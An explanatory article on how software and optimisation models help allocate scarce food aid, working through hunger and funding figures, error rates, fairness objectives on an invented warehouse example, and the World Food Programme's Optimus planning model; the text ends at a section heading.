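# Rationing Scarce Food with AI: How Automated Allocation Decides Who Eats

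## What it means to ration food by algorithm

Rationing food means sharing out a limited supply by rule instead of by price. Governments have done it in wartime with coupon books, and aid agencies do it today with lists of names. Rationing by algorithm means that software does part of this work, such as calculating how much grain to send to each district, ranking households by estimated need, or checking a fingerprint against a stored one before a shopkeeper hands over the food. The algorithm can be a simple formula that adds up points for a household's roof, livestock and number of children, or a model trained on satellite images.

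### The shortage

Food is rationed when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. In its outlook for 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food agency and the world's largest humanitarian organisation, counted 318 million people in acute hunger, more than double the number in 2019, and planned to help 110 million people for $13 billion (WFP, 2025). Even a fully funded plan would have covered about a third as many people as were hungry. The hunger count rests mainly on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-step scale. People in phase 3 (crisis), phase 4 (emergency) or phase 5 (catastrophe or famine) count as acutely hungry and need urgent help.

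The figure of 266 million in newer publications does not show that hunger has fallen, because it covers only 47 countries and territories. World Food Program USA's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) explains that another 18 had no comparable data for 2025. Just three of those 18 (Burkina Faso, the Republic of Congo and Ethiopia) had more than 27 million people in need the year before. Among the populations that analysts did cover, the hungry share rose slightly, from 22.7% to 22.9%, according to WFP's (2026) update on the humanitarian response.

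WFP's funding fell at the same time, probably by between a third and two fifths in 2025. The agency put the drop at 40%, and that figure was widely repeated, but it never quite matched WFP's own dollar figures. A fall from $9.8 billion to the $6.4 billion it then expected is 35%. WFP's *Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026), a later presentation by its finance division, gives $6.5 billion in confirmed contributions, which is down 33% and well under half of what its operations required. In a draft management plan for 2027–2029, WFP restates the year's income as $6.1 billion after accounting adjustments, which would make the fall about 38% if the 2024 figure needs no similar correction.

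For 2027, WFP wants $12.1 billion to help 91 million people. It will probably not get it. By 20 November 2026 donors had covered only half of the 2026 appeal, according to Reuters' *UN cuts food aid target despite looming hunger crisis* (2026), and the draft management plan projects income of about $6.3 billion a year until 2029. A crude division gives a feel for what that means. The 2027 plan works out at roughly $133 a person, so $6.3 billion would pay for about 47 million people at the planned level, or for all 91 million at half of it. (Real budgets carry fixed costs and donors' conditions, so neither option is quite available.)

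Judging by the savings WFP reports, better software will not close a gap of that size. SCOUT, its AI-powered tool for deciding where to buy, store and deliver food, saved $5 million in two years, and the agency projects future savings of $25 million a year. That projected annual saving is less than half of one percent of the nearly $6 billion shortfall. Magan Naidoo, WFP's chief data officer, has suggested that AI could improve operational efficiency and predictive accuracy by as much as 30 to 50%, but *UN hopes AI tech can aid the starving as funding collapses*, the Straits Times article that reports his claim, includes no measurement to support it. For now, these tools will probably do more to determine who gets the available food than to reduce the shortfall.

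### Starving beside a full warehouse

A shortage of aid money is different from a shortage of food, and the economist Amartya Sen showed why the difference matters. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people starve when they have no effective claim on food, which can happen even when there is plenty nearby. A person begins with an endowment, such as land or the ability to work, and can turn it into food by growing crops, selling labour, trading, or drawing on state benefits. Sen called everything a person could lawfully obtain in these ways their entitlement. If it doesn't include enough food, the person goes hungry however large the national harvest is.

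His best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943. Sen estimated that the province's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond the wages of farm labourers, and by his estimate around three million people died. Other economists, including Peter Bowbrick, have disputed the harvest figures, and a bad enough harvest would partly explain the famine. But Sen also found that Bangladesh had more food per head in 1974, when it suffered a famine, than in the years on either side.

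For a family that lives on aid, a place on the ration list is most of its entitlement to food. If the family is removed from the list, it loses that claim even though the food supply hasn't changed, so allocation deserves the same attention as supply. Sen's account of entitlement deals with lawful claims and covers force and blockade poorly. In 2025, the year the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza, WFP held 170,000 metric tons of food in the supply corridors there for months, waiting for a ceasefire, and no selection formula would have moved it.

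### Five decisions and the software behind them

Deciding how much food to buy and where to buy it is a matter of budgets and prices, so it suits mathematical optimisation. A program searches possible plans for the one that best meets an objective, such as lowest cost, within constraints such as a spending limit or a minimum ration. The choice of objective can affect who gets food. In South Sudan, airdrops are the only way to reach some very vulnerable people, but they cost about 70 times as much as delivery by land, so a program that maximised only the number of people fed per dollar would leave those people out.

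Agencies next choose which areas to serve, mostly by fixed rules. A strategic evaluation that WFP (2026) published in January found that the agency commonly picks areas in IPC phase 3 or above, and narrows to phases 4 and 5 when it has to. Machine learning, in which a program derives its own rule from past examples, is used in forecasts such as WFP's HungerMap Live to estimate hunger where surveys are late or missing. An area rule treats everyone on the same side of a boundary alike, whatever their individual needs. The United Nations' 2026 plan for Haiti, for example, concentrates on areas where several kinds of need are severe at once, but over 60% of the country's people in phase 4 live outside those areas.

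Two terms that outsiders tend to confuse describe how households are chosen within an area. *Targeting* is selecting the communities, households or people who are eligible for help. *Prioritisation* is deciding who among the eligible gets help, and how much, when there is not enough for all. Carl Skau, then WFP's deputy executive director, described prioritisation to Harisi (2026) in *WFP warns 'we're having to cut people off'*, saying that the agency was ending aid to widowed mothers with many children and knew that children would die as a result.

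Most selection of households still involves little computing. The evaluation found that community-based methods, in which local people help identify who needs aid, were the most common in general food aid. Neighbours know things that databases don't contain, and communities tend to accept the outcome, but without safeguards local elites can get their own people onto the list. Where census data and surveys exist, WFP often uses formulas. Because nobody can observe poverty directly across a million homes, these formulas need a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. A *proxy means test* estimates a household's poverty from traits that are easy to see, and WFP developed one in Jordan with the UN refugee agency and the World Bank. A statistician may set the weights in such a formula by hand or use a machine-learning model to derive them from data. Digital tools can also help aid reach more people. In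 besieged parts of Sudan, where WFP had reached nobody for two years, 150,000 people got help after the agency let them register themselves online and sent the money digitally.

Planners calculate the size of a ration mostly by arithmetic, starting from 2,100 kilocalories per person per day. WFP guidance also uses a survival line of 1,500 kilocalories, about 70% of that standard. Under the guidance, offices should avoid letting food aid fall below 70% of daily needs after allowing for what families can provide themselves. Whether to give small rations to many people or adequate rations to fewer is a policy choice, which WFP's *Considerations for prioritising humanitarian assistance* calls breadth against depth. This choice also affects how to read the headline numbers. WFP reached 121 million people in 2025, a figure that includes everyone who received any assistance.

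Face and fingerprint matching can check whether the person collecting food is the person on the list by comparing a new scan with the one on file. The same technique can search a whole register for people who appear twice. In *AI is an accelerator, not replacement for humans*, Naidoo told Mukherjee (2026) that WFP's version compares photographs across millions of records. Both uses can produce false matches or fail to find real ones. A false match may merge two strangers into one entitlement, and a failed match can send an eligible person home hungry.

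Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have a much smaller role in rationing food. The use Naidoo described at WFP was drafting press releases, which staff then approved. He also warned of "shadow AI", meaning staff trying out tools on their own without institutional safeguards, so there may be uses beyond the official ones. Researchers have asked language models to divide scarce goods in experiments, but that is quite different from running a food programme.

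Most of the software in use either proposes a plan or ranking that officials can change, or screens people, accepting some and rejecting others. None of the systems in WFP's evaluation or its 2026 outlook runs a whole population's food supply alone, though a government could have built one in secret. WFP officials describe the hard choices as made by people. "Our teams are having to make very difficult decisions on the ground," Matthew Hollingworth, an assistant executive director, said in WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026).

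Even so, advice can become a decision without anyone deliberately making one. According to the evaluation, once an office has fixed the number of people it will help, often while it is still choosing areas, it sets the budget, buys the food and signs contracts with its partners. This leaves little in reserve for a family that appeals and turns out to be right. An early estimate of need, whether from a model or another source, can therefore limit what everyone later in the process can do, including the people whose job is to correct it.

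### Counting the people a system misses

Selection can fail by denying food to people who meet the stated criteria (*exclusion errors*) or by giving it to people who do not (*inclusion errors*). Suppose a village has 100 households, 40 of which meet the criteria, and there are 30 rations to give out.

| | Receives food | Receives nothing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meets the criteria | 24 | 16 | 40 |
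| Does not meet them | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The exclusion error rate is 16 out of the 40 eligible households, or 40%. The inclusion error rate is 6 out of the 30 recipients, or 20%. Some analysts divide those 6 by the 60 ineligible households instead and get 10%, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

The 16 missed households have two separate causes. Ten would have gone without under any list, because there were 40 claims and 30 rations. Only the other six lost out to a mistake, one for each ration that went to a household outside the criteria. In general, if *N* households are eligible, the programme hands out all *R* of its rations (with *R* no larger than *N*), and *W* of them go to the wrong households, then

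missed households = (*N* − *R*) + *W*.

A better algorithm can reduce *W* but not *N* − *R*, which is the larger term in the present crisis. According to WFP's *Annual performance report for 2025* (2026), the agency covered 25% of the acutely hungry people in the countries where it was running emergency programmes, so even a list with no errors would miss three out of four.

An easier way to improve the score is to change the criteria. If the village's committee rewrites them to cover only the 30 worst-off households, a perfect selection shows no errors of either kind, even though ten families who qualified last month still have nothing to eat. This need not be a deliberate trick, since agencies narrow their criteria when money runs out. But how reassuring a low exclusion error is depends on how the criteria define who should be included.

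For most real programmes, the table would be largely blank. WFP does not systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors, and its evaluators note that earlier audits had raised the same problem. Jordan was the only one of the seven countries they studied where the agency compared hunger among people who received aid with hunger among people who did not. In Haiti it asked people whether they thought the right families had been chosen, which is useful but measures opinion. An office that replaces a village committee with a scoring model will usually have no earlier error rate for comparison.

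## How the choice of objective decides who goes without

Even a list with no errors can have more people on it than there are rations, and then someone has to choose among people who all qualify. When software makes or proposes that choice, the result depends on the objective its designers gave it. "Deliver as much food as we can" and "help as many people as we can" both sound reasonable, but in a shortage they leave different people hungry.

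A small invented example shows how different the results can be. A warehouse sends out 900,000 kcal of food a day for 1,000 people in three places. Town A has 500 people, each with 900 kcal a day of their own. Village B has 300 people with 600 kcal each. The remote settlement C has 200 people with nothing at all, and half of any food sent there disappears on the way. Bringing everyone up to the survival line of 1,500 kcal would take 1,170,000 kcal a day, so the warehouse has about 77% of what it needs. (Real people differ in age and health, and they share and trade food. The example ignores all of that.)

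### One warehouse, six rules

A manager who wants to deliver the most food sends nothing to C, because only half of the food sent there arrives. All 900,000 kcal then reach A and B. The split between those two doesn't affect the total, so a program could give everything to A, at 2,700 kcal a head, leave B with only its own 600, and still deliver the maximum.

If the manager instead maximizes the number of people who reach the survival line of 1,500 kcal, food goes first to A, where each person needs 600 more, and then to B, where each needs 900. In C, 3,000 kcal must leave the warehouse for each person to end up with 1,500. Bringing everyone in A and B to the line takes 570,000 kcal, and the remaining 330,000 is enough for 110 people in C. That puts 910 people at the line and leaves 90 in C with nothing. Spreading the food in C more thinly would lower the score, because a person on 1,400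 kcal counts for no more than a person on zero.

Sending everyone an equal amount, 900 kcal each, still leaves people in A with 1,800, people in B with 1,500 and people in C with 450.

Another approach is to raise the lowest intake as far as it will go. Economists call this *max-min* and usually link it to the philosopher John Rawls. Here there is enough food to bring everyone to the same level *L*, which comes from setting the food each place needs equal to the food available:

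500(*L* − 900) + 300(*L* − 600) + 2 × 200*L* = 900,000, so *L* = 1,275.

Everyone eats 1,275 kcal, which is below the survival line. More than half the food goes to C, where half of it is lost, so only 645,000 kcal arrive in total, 28% fewer than under the plan that delivers the most.

The last two rules use shortfalls, the difference between what a person eats and 1,500 kcal. Minimising the total shortfall means filling A and B first, because food sent there reduces it twice as much as food sent to C. This leaves people in C with 165,000 kcal to eat, but the rule doesn't determine how to divide it among them. Feeding 110 people fully and 90 not at all leaves the same total shortfall as giving all 200 people 825 kcal each.

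Minimising the sum of *squared* shortfalls breaks that tie. One person who is 1,000 kcal short adds as much to the total as four people who are each 500 kcal short. The best plan moves food to C until the shortfall per person there falls to twice that in A and B. Beyond that point, sending more would raise the total because some food is lost on the road. People in A and B get 1,331 kcal and people in C get 1,162.

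| Rule | Intake in A | Intake in B | Intake in C | Aid that arrives | People at 1,500 or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most kcal delivered | 900 or more | 600 or more | 0 | 900,000 | 800 at most |
| Most people at 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 for 110, 0 for 90 | 735,000 | 910 |
| Equal amounts sent | 1,800 | 1,500 | 450 | 810,000 | 800 |
| Highest minimum (max-min) | 1,275 | 1,275 | 1,275 | 645,000 | 0 |
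| Least total shortfall | 1,500 | 1,500 | 825 on average | 735,000 | 800 to 910 |
| Least squared shortfall | 1,331 | 1,331 | 1,162 | 667,500 | 0 |

Although the food, people and roads are the same in every row, C's share of the food that leaves the warehouse ranges from 0% to 57%.

### Measuring hunger by its depth

Counting the people below a line, adding up their shortfalls and adding up the squares of those shortfalls are three cases of one formula, the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke index, introduced in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 1984). The index suits food unusually well because it came out of work on food. In the late 1970s Thorbecke was advising Kenya's government on a development plan built around malnutrition, and he wanted a way to sum up how far households fell short of the calories they needed (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010, *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke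 Poverty Measures*).

The formula takes each person's shortfall as a share of the line, raises it to a power *k*, and averages over the whole population:

*P*ₖ = (1/*n*) × Σ ((*z* − *y*ᵢ) / *z*)^*k*

Here *z* is the line, *y*ᵢ is what person *i* has, *n* is the number of people, and the sum covers only people below the line. (Economists usually write the power *k* as α, but another fairness formula uses α for something else.) With *k* = 0, every poor person scores 1, so the index is the share of people who are poor. With *k* = 1, it is the average gap. With *k* = 2, each gap is weighted by its own size, so a gap twice as large adds four times as much.

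The table below shows how the warehouse plans score on all three versions, where lower is better. The row for least total shortfall uses the version of that plan that gives everyone in C 825 kcal.

| Plan | Share below the line (*P*₀) | Average gap (*P*₁) | Squared gap (*P*₂) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No aid at all | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.388 |
| Most people at 1,500 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| Equal amounts sent | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.098 |
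| Highest minimum (max-min) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.023 |
| Least total shortfall | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.041 |
| Least squared shortfall | 1.00 | 0.135 | 0.020 |

Feeding everyone 1,275 kcal scores the same on the headcount as distributing no food, because it brings no one above the line. The plan that scores best on the headcount has a squared gap more than four times as large as the best available plan's. An agency that reports only how many people it brought above a line has therefore already chosen the headcount over the squared gap.

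The economists François Bourguignon and Gary Fields worked out whom each version favours when a planner knows everyone's income and can send money anywhere at no cost. As Foster and colleagues summarise the result, a planner using any power below 1 helps the least poor first, because lifting them over the line takes the least money. With a power of exactly 1, the planner can split the money among the poor in any way, provided nobody goes over the line. With any power above 1, the planner raises the poorest person to the level of the next poorest, then raises both together, and so on. Foster and colleagues count this result as a reason to reject the headcount as an objective, and it is hard to disagree when food is scarce.

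This result can fail when some food is lost in delivery. With squared gaps, the value of sending one more kcal somewhere is proportional to the gap there multiplied by the fraction of the food that arrives. Before any food is sent, that product is 600 in A, 900 in B and 750 in C, where the gap is 1,500 but only half the food arrives. So if the warehouse had only 45,000 kcal a day, the squared-gap rule would send all of it to B and none to C, although everyone in C has nothing. Raising the power from 2 to 3 would put C first. Even if an agency adopts a formula known for favouring the poorest, a bad road can stop the formula from doing so.

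A worse defect, shared by all versions of the index, is that they can improve when hungry people die. Suppose the manager brings 910 people to the survival line and the 90 people in C who get nothing die. The next survey covers only the 910 survivors, all on 1,500 kcal, so every version of the index falls to zero. Foster and colleagues discuss a repair by Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee, who would keep a poor person who dies early in the data, at the low income they would probably have had, until they would have reached a normal lifespan. That stops deaths from registering as progress, but someone has to estimate how many years of life each person lost to poverty and what they would have earned. A cruder precaution for a food programme is to publish deaths next to the hunger figures and keep the original population as the denominator.

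### A dial for fairness, and its price

A survival line is a blunt thing to build an objective around, since nobody's body works fine at 1,500 kcal and fails at 1,499. Engineers and economists often use a family of formulas with no line in it at all. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, study the best-known one, *alpha-fairness*, which goes back to the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on inequality. The planner picks the plan that maximises

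*W* = Σ *u*ᵢ^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or Σ log *u*ᵢ when α = 1,

where *u*ᵢ is how well off person *i* ends up and α is a number the planner chooses. At α = 0 the formula is a plain sum, so a gain counts the same whoever gets it. At α = 1 equal *percentage* gains count the same, which economists call proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the formula turns into max-min. In between, α works like a dial for how much a planner minds inequality.

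Bertsimas and colleagues also put a number on what turning the dial costs. Their *price of fairness* is the share of the largest possible total that the fairer plan gives up:

price of fairness = (largest total − total under the fair plan) / largest total.

If *u* is the number of kcal a person eats, counting both their own food and aid, the warehouse gives these results:

| α | Intake in A and B | Intake in C | Price of fairness |
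|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,913 on average | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 425 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 1,530 | 765 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,413 | 999 | 13.1% |
| no limit (max-min) | 1,275 | 1,275 | 16.7% |

Any α above zero sends some food to C, but the amount can be too small to matter. At α = 0.1, each person there would get less than 2 kcal a day, yet the agency could truthfully tell its donors that its software includes a fairness term. At the popular middle setting, α = 1, people in A and B get slightly more than the survival line while people in C get about half of it, because the formula doesn't include the survival line and so gives no special importance to reaching it.

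Max-min loses 255,000 kcal more on the road than the plan that delivers the most. That is 16.7% of everything the thousand people could have eaten, or 28% of the aid alone. Both figures are correct, but a defender of max-min would probably cite the smaller one and a critic the larger.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove limits on how much of the total benefit can be lost by choosing a fair allocation, for the case in which every party could do equally well if the planner served it alone. Their bound rises with the number of parties and with α, and for max-min among twenty parties it is about 82%. They also construct examples that come close to the bounds, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the loss will be small. The loss is fairly small at the warehouse only because just one place is hard to reach and half the food sent there still arrives. If 90% of the food sent to C disappeared, max-min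 would produce a plan that nobody I know of would defend. It would send all 900,000 kcal to C, lose 810,000 of it on the way, and leave the people there with 450 kcal each while A and B received nothing.

Bertsimas and colleagues also measure the opposite loss, which is how much less the worst-off party gets when the planner gives more weight to efficiency. If half the food sent to C arrives, moving from max-min to α = 1 delivers 102,000 kcal more a day in total, but cuts what each person in C gets by 40%, from 1,275 kcal to 765. A manager who sees only the increase in the total will find the change easy to approve.

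### The weight inside a plan

The plan that delivers the most food can be rewritten as a judgment about the value of feeding people in C. If each kcal eaten in A or B has a value of 1 and each kcal eaten in C has a value of *w*, then sending 1 kcal to A adds 1 to the score, and sending it to C adds *w*/2, because half is lost. So C gets food only if *w*/2 is at least 1, which means that a kcal eaten in C has to count at least twice as much as a kcal eaten anywhere else. Economists call a number like *w* a *welfare weight*, and it is *implicit* when the plan depends on it but nobody wrote it down. A manager who maximises total deliveries has set *w* to 1, probably without realising it.

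A weight of 1 values every kilocalorie equally, no matter who eats it. The next 100 kcal probably matter far more to someone who has eaten nothing than to someone who has already eaten 1,900, and a planner who cares equally about both people can choose a weight well above 2 for that reason alone.

Giving C a larger fixed weight doesn't work well. At *w* = 2 the two destinations tie. At *w* = 2.01 the program sends everything to C, where people get 2,250 kcal each, and A and B get none. Fixed weights cause this jump because they count a person's thousandth kcal as much as the first. Squared shortfalls and alpha-fairness avoid it by reducing the weight as a person eats more. Under the squared-shortfall plan, people in C end up with twice the shortfall and therefore twice the weight. This exactly offsets the loss on the road, so the program stops shifting food.

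Economists have also worked backwards from lists of recipients in real programmes to infer the weights behind them. If a planner sends food to A and B but none to C, an observer can infer a weight of 2 or less. This holds only if the planner knew about the losses and could send food anywhere. If an armed group blocked the road to C, the deliveries would be the same as if the planner didn't care about C. An implicit weight is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives, though it is a good reason to ask an agency for an explanation.

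### Rules that maximise nothing

Institutions were allocating kidneys, school places and military service long before anyone wrote objective functions for them, and many of their rules don't maximise anything. The political theorist Jon Elster studied such rules in a 1992 book, calling them *local justice*. In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, Das (2021) applies Elster's account to software, including for allocating food donations. He objects that programmers take their objectives from economics (a sum, a minimum, sometimes a product) when societies have often settled on something else.

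If the manager holds a lottery, drawing names and bringing each winner up to 1,500 kcal until the food runs out, about 769 of the 1,000 people win. Everyone has the same 77% chance wherever they live, and no plan in the table offers that equality. On average, the losers include 46 people in C who have nothing to eat and about 115 people in A who would have needed little food to reach 1,500 kcal.

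 The other losers, about 115 people in A and 69 in B, at least have some food of their own.

If a queue forms at the warehouse, people from C arrive last because they have the longest walk. If the order follows the date of registration, it favours whichever place the registration team visited first. Categories, such as women and children first on a lifeboat, are quick to apply and easy to explain, but they don't settle every allocation. A rule that serves "people with no food of their own" uses 600,000 kcal to bring all of C to the survival line, but doesn't determine who gets the remaining 300,000.

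Even "equal shares" can mean several different rules. If equal amounts leave the warehouse, C gets 450 kcal a head. If equal amounts arrive, everyone gets 750 kcal of aid, and people eat 1,650 kcal in A, 1,350 in B and 750 in C. If intake is equal, everyone eats 1,275 kcal, which is the max-min plan. An official who promises equality without saying which of these amounts should be equal leaves most of the decision to whoever writes the program.

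Das is most interested in principles that depend on a person's welfare, because prediction can help with those. He formalises three from Elster: serve whoever is worst off beforehand, whoever will be best off afterwards, or whoever gains the most. Suppose the manager has one 900-kcal parcel left. Someone in C is worst off, with nothing. Someone in A would be best off afterwards, ending the day on 1,800 kcal. Someone in A or B would gain the most kcal, since only 450 would survive the trip to C. But if the manager measures gain as a better chance of staying alive, the answer may well be C again, so the choice of measure can conceal a good deal of moral disagreement.

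Das doesn't think any of the three is right everywhere. Battlefield medics follow the largest gain and pass over both the lightly wounded and those they can't save. Transplant systems often put the sickest patients first, even where treating healthier patients earlier might do more good overall, because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. This is also a reason to send food to C, though none of the formulas above includes it. If C were refused, everybody would have reason to feel that way, including people in A who might one day be in C's position.

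Each institution sets its own rule for the good it allocates, and Das points out that a series of locally just decisions can add up to an injustice against one group. The road that halves C's food presumably makes its clinic and school expensive too. Three offices could each have a respectable argument for serving C last, and no office would be responsible for the combined effect.

The choice of rule also affects whether people report honestly. Under max-min, a person in A who hides 300 kcal of their own food looks like a person in B and collects almost exactly 300 kcal more in aid. Das describes research with Andrew Estornell and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik on using audits to make honest reporting worthwhile. It found that scarcity makes the problem fundamentally different from one where anyone above a threshold gets served. Under a lottery, people gain nothing by understating what they have, but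 they can improve their odds by registering twice.

### Can anyone code a moral choice?

In The National's *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026), Mukesh Kapila, a former UN humanitarian coordinator in Sudan, argues that "life-saving", the standard agencies use to ration aid, takes on incompatible meanings when someone has to decide whom to serve and how. Choosing between those meanings is a moral act, he writes, and "impossible to code into an algorithm". In his view, a system that seems to make the choice fairer uses the factors that someone could count and imposes them as if they were objective.

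Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Bringing the most people to the survival line and raising the lowest intake are two of the incompatible meanings of "life-saving", and each takes a few lines of code. A lottery takes even fewer. Keeping the software out doesn't avoid the choice either. If the manager goes by instinct and sends 100,000 kcal to C, each person there gets 250 kcal, which is as exact a decision as any row in the table. Kapila partly concedes this when he says that aid workers already run a kind of AI by hand, with severity scores and spreadsheets.

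No program can establish which rule is the right one. Bertsimas and colleagues, who don't oppose formulas, accept that no principle of fairness is universally accepted. If Kapila means that the choice of objective is a moral decision that calculation can't replace, he is right, and the warehouse is a decent illustration of his point.

The best argument for writing the choice down anyway is that other people can then object to it. Mexico wrote its choice into the law behind Progresa, the cash-transfer programme it launched in 1997. The law required the government to target by the squared-gap index and, according to Foster and colleagues, prints the formula, so a legislator who thought the power should be 3 could propose an amendment.

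A model for food banks shows how much an outsider can learn from one line of mathematics. Firouz, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On the Equity-Efficiency Trade-off in Food-Bank Network Operations*, divide donations among local charities by maximising

Σ [*β*ᵢ − *θ*(*β* − *β*ᵢ)],

where *β*ᵢ is the share of charity *i*'s demand that the food bank meets, *β* is the highest such share in the network, and *θ* is a penalty for falling behind it. With *θ* at zero only efficiency matters, and with a large enough *θ* every charity gets the same share. One of their small examples shows what strict equality can cost. A food bank has 5 units for two charities, which need 4 and 8 units, but the first can handle only 1. Equal shares of 25% mean giving them 1 and 2, so 2 units go to waste that the second charity could have used, and the first is no better off for it.

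The formula also contains a second, less obvious weight. Because the efficiency term adds up *shares* of demand, a kilogram sent to a charity that needs 100 kg raises the score ten times as much as a kilogram sent to one that needs 1,000 kg. Firouz and colleagues note that their efficient solution fills the smallest charities first, but they present this as a step in the algorithm, not as a judgement about who deserves food. A food bank may or may not want to favour small charities. Either way, its board can find the preference in the formula and debate it, which would be much harder if a manager had the same preference and never mentioned it.

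People who decide without a formula can be dreadful at it, too. Das recalls the Seattle committee that chose which patients would get dialysis in the 1960s and leaned heavily on social worth, which in practice meant economic status. Its members presumably felt the burden that Kapila wants humans to go on feeling, and it didn't stop them. (Das draws a warning for programmers from the same case, since software that learns its objective from people's judgements may learn that sort of judgement.)

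The claim that every allocation implies weights has limits. An analyst could calculate from the lottery's results that the winners' hunger counted and the losers' didn't, but that would be a silly description of a process people value for giving everyone the same chance. A rule based only on who ends up with what would treat a fair draw and a rigged one with the same result the same way. A stated weight is also of little use to people in C if they never see it or have no one to complain to. For this reason, Kapila's fear that software makes responsibility diffuse still stands, whatever one thinks about coding.

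His argument is strongest for systems that learn from past decisions. If agencies neglected a crisis for years, he argues, a model trained on their records learns to give that crisis low priority. Nobody wrote that weight, so there is no line in a statute to amend and no *θ* for a board to question. Someone would first need access to the model or its results to work out the weight from its choices, as with the factor of 2 for settlement C.

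## Planning food baskets and supply routes at the World Food Programme

WFP has published the mathematics of Optimus, one of its main planning tools, so an outsider can check whom the tool could leave without food. Optimus is a web application that plans what food an operation should buy, where to buy it and how to deliver it. It grew out of a 2013 attempt to plan the Syria operation with Excel's built-in solver. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (Peters, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes the model and three crises in which WFP used it. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for WFP. By WFP's count, 44 of its operations have used Optimus.

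### Asking for nutrients instead of foods

Planners traditionally started from a fixed basket, with a set number of grams of rice, beans and oil per person, and looked for the cheapest way to deliver it. Optimus starts from a daily requirement for each nutrient. Peters and colleagues track eleven: energy, protein, fat, and eight vitamins and minerals. Optimus can use any mix of foods that meets these requirements, so it can choose the basket and the supply route together.

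Choosing foods and supply routes separately can produce the wrong basket. For Nigeria, WFP had paid an average of $0.36 a kilogram for sorghum and $0.24 for wheat, so a planner comparing purchase prices would have picked wheat. With transport and other costs included, sorghum cost $0.86 a kilogram and wheat $0.87, and sorghum was the most cost-effective cereal across all the nutrients.

A simplified version of the model, without the separate months and the special rations for groups such as young children, has three main unknowns. *F*ᵢⱼₖ is the number of tonnes of food *k* that WFP moves from place *i* to place *j*. *R*ₖ is the number of grams of food *k* in each person's daily ration. *S*ₗ is the share of the requirement for nutrient *l* that the ration fails to cover. The program picks values that make the total cost as small as possible:

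minimise Σ *c*ᵢⱼₖ *F*ᵢⱼₖ

where *c*ᵢⱼₖ is the cost per tonne of buying or moving the food. Every plan must meet these constraints:

1. At each port and warehouse, the food going out equals the food coming in plus any stock already there.
2. At each delivery point *i*, the food that arrives equals what the people there are due: 1,000,000 × Σⱼ *F*ⱼᵢₖ = *n*ᵢ × *d* × *R*ₖ, for *n*ᵢ people and *d* days. (The million converts tonnes to grams.)
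3. For each nutrient, Σₖ *v*ₖₗ *R*ₖ = *q*ₗ × (1 − *S*ₗ + *O*ₗ), where *v*ₖₗ is the amount in a gram of food *k*, *q*ₗ is the daily requirement and *O*ₗ is any surplus.
4. Average coverage reaches a target *T* that the user sets: (1/11) × Σₗ (1 − *S*ₗ) ≥ *T*.
5. No supplier, road or port handles more than its capacity.
6. The ration stays between a minimum and a maximum for each food group, such as 250 to 500 grams of cereals.

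None of the unknowns can be negative. The full version plans each month separately. It can also include vouchers for set amounts of particular foods as a way to supply some of the food, by treating a local market as a supplier right next to the people it serves. This version is a *mixed-integer linear programme*. It is linear because costs and limits are sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, and mixed-integer because some unknowns are yes-or-no choices, such as whether to buy from a given source in a given month.

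Optimus nearly always minimises cost. Earlier versions let users maximise something else, such as nutrition or speed, but those problems took 3 to 20 times as long to solve, so the team dropped the option. An officer now enters the other goals as constraints. For instance, the plan must cover the whole nutrient gap, buy 30% of the food locally and take no more than three months. The program then finds the cheapest plan that meets them. Most of the moral choices in an Optimus plan are therefore in its constraints.

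### Adding up vitamins

The average in the fourth constraint is the *nutrient value score*, which *Enhancing Nutrition* (Ryckembusch, Frega and colleagues, 2013) introduced to rate food baskets. In Optimus's version, the program calculates what percentage of each of the eleven requirements the basket covers, caps each percentage at 100% and averages them.

The cap stops a surplus of one nutrient from making up for a lack of another, but the average still counts every nutrient equally. A basket that fully covers ten nutrients and contains no vitamin C scores 91%, the same as one that supplies 91% of everything. People who lived on the first basket for long enough would get scurvy. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that the score can hide a missing nutrient, and at the time of writing they were working with WFP's nutritionists on a better one.

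A cost-minimising program will leave such gaps if they save money. In one operation, lowering the target from 100% to 95% cut the monthly cost from $10.8 million to $8.8 million, because the program could skip whatever was most expensive to supply. A separate rule limits the shortfall in energy, protein and fat to 10% each, so the larger shortfalls under a lower target are in vitamins and minerals.

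Dividing the score by the cost gives the *omega value*, or nutrition per dollar. WFP's *Innovative Food Assistance Instruments*, a short note on the method, presents it as a way to help choose between food, cash and vouchers. The original study, *Enhancing Nutrition*, compares food deliveries only with vouchers for particular foods, and leaves out cash and any goal besides nutrition.

We can use the Nigerian costs and the nutrient contents that Peters and colleagues list to calculate the ratio for a person who eats only one cereal. The first two rations in this table supply 2,100 kcal, and the third supplies half that.

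| Daily ration | Nutrient value score | Cost | Points per dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 583 g of rice | 38% | $0.66 | 58 |
| 627 g of sorghum | 59% | $0.54 | 110 |
| 313 g of sorghum | 41% | $0.27 | 153 |

Sorghum scores higher than rice on this ratio, but half a ration of sorghum also scores higher than a whole one, because the whole ration contains more than twice the required thiamine and niacin and the surplus doesn't count. An agency that maximised this ratio alone could halve the rations of people with no other food and report better value for money. The ratio is safer for comparing baskets of about the same size. Optimus mostly avoids the problem by fixing the nutrition target first and then minimising cost.

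### Iraq, Yemen and a drought

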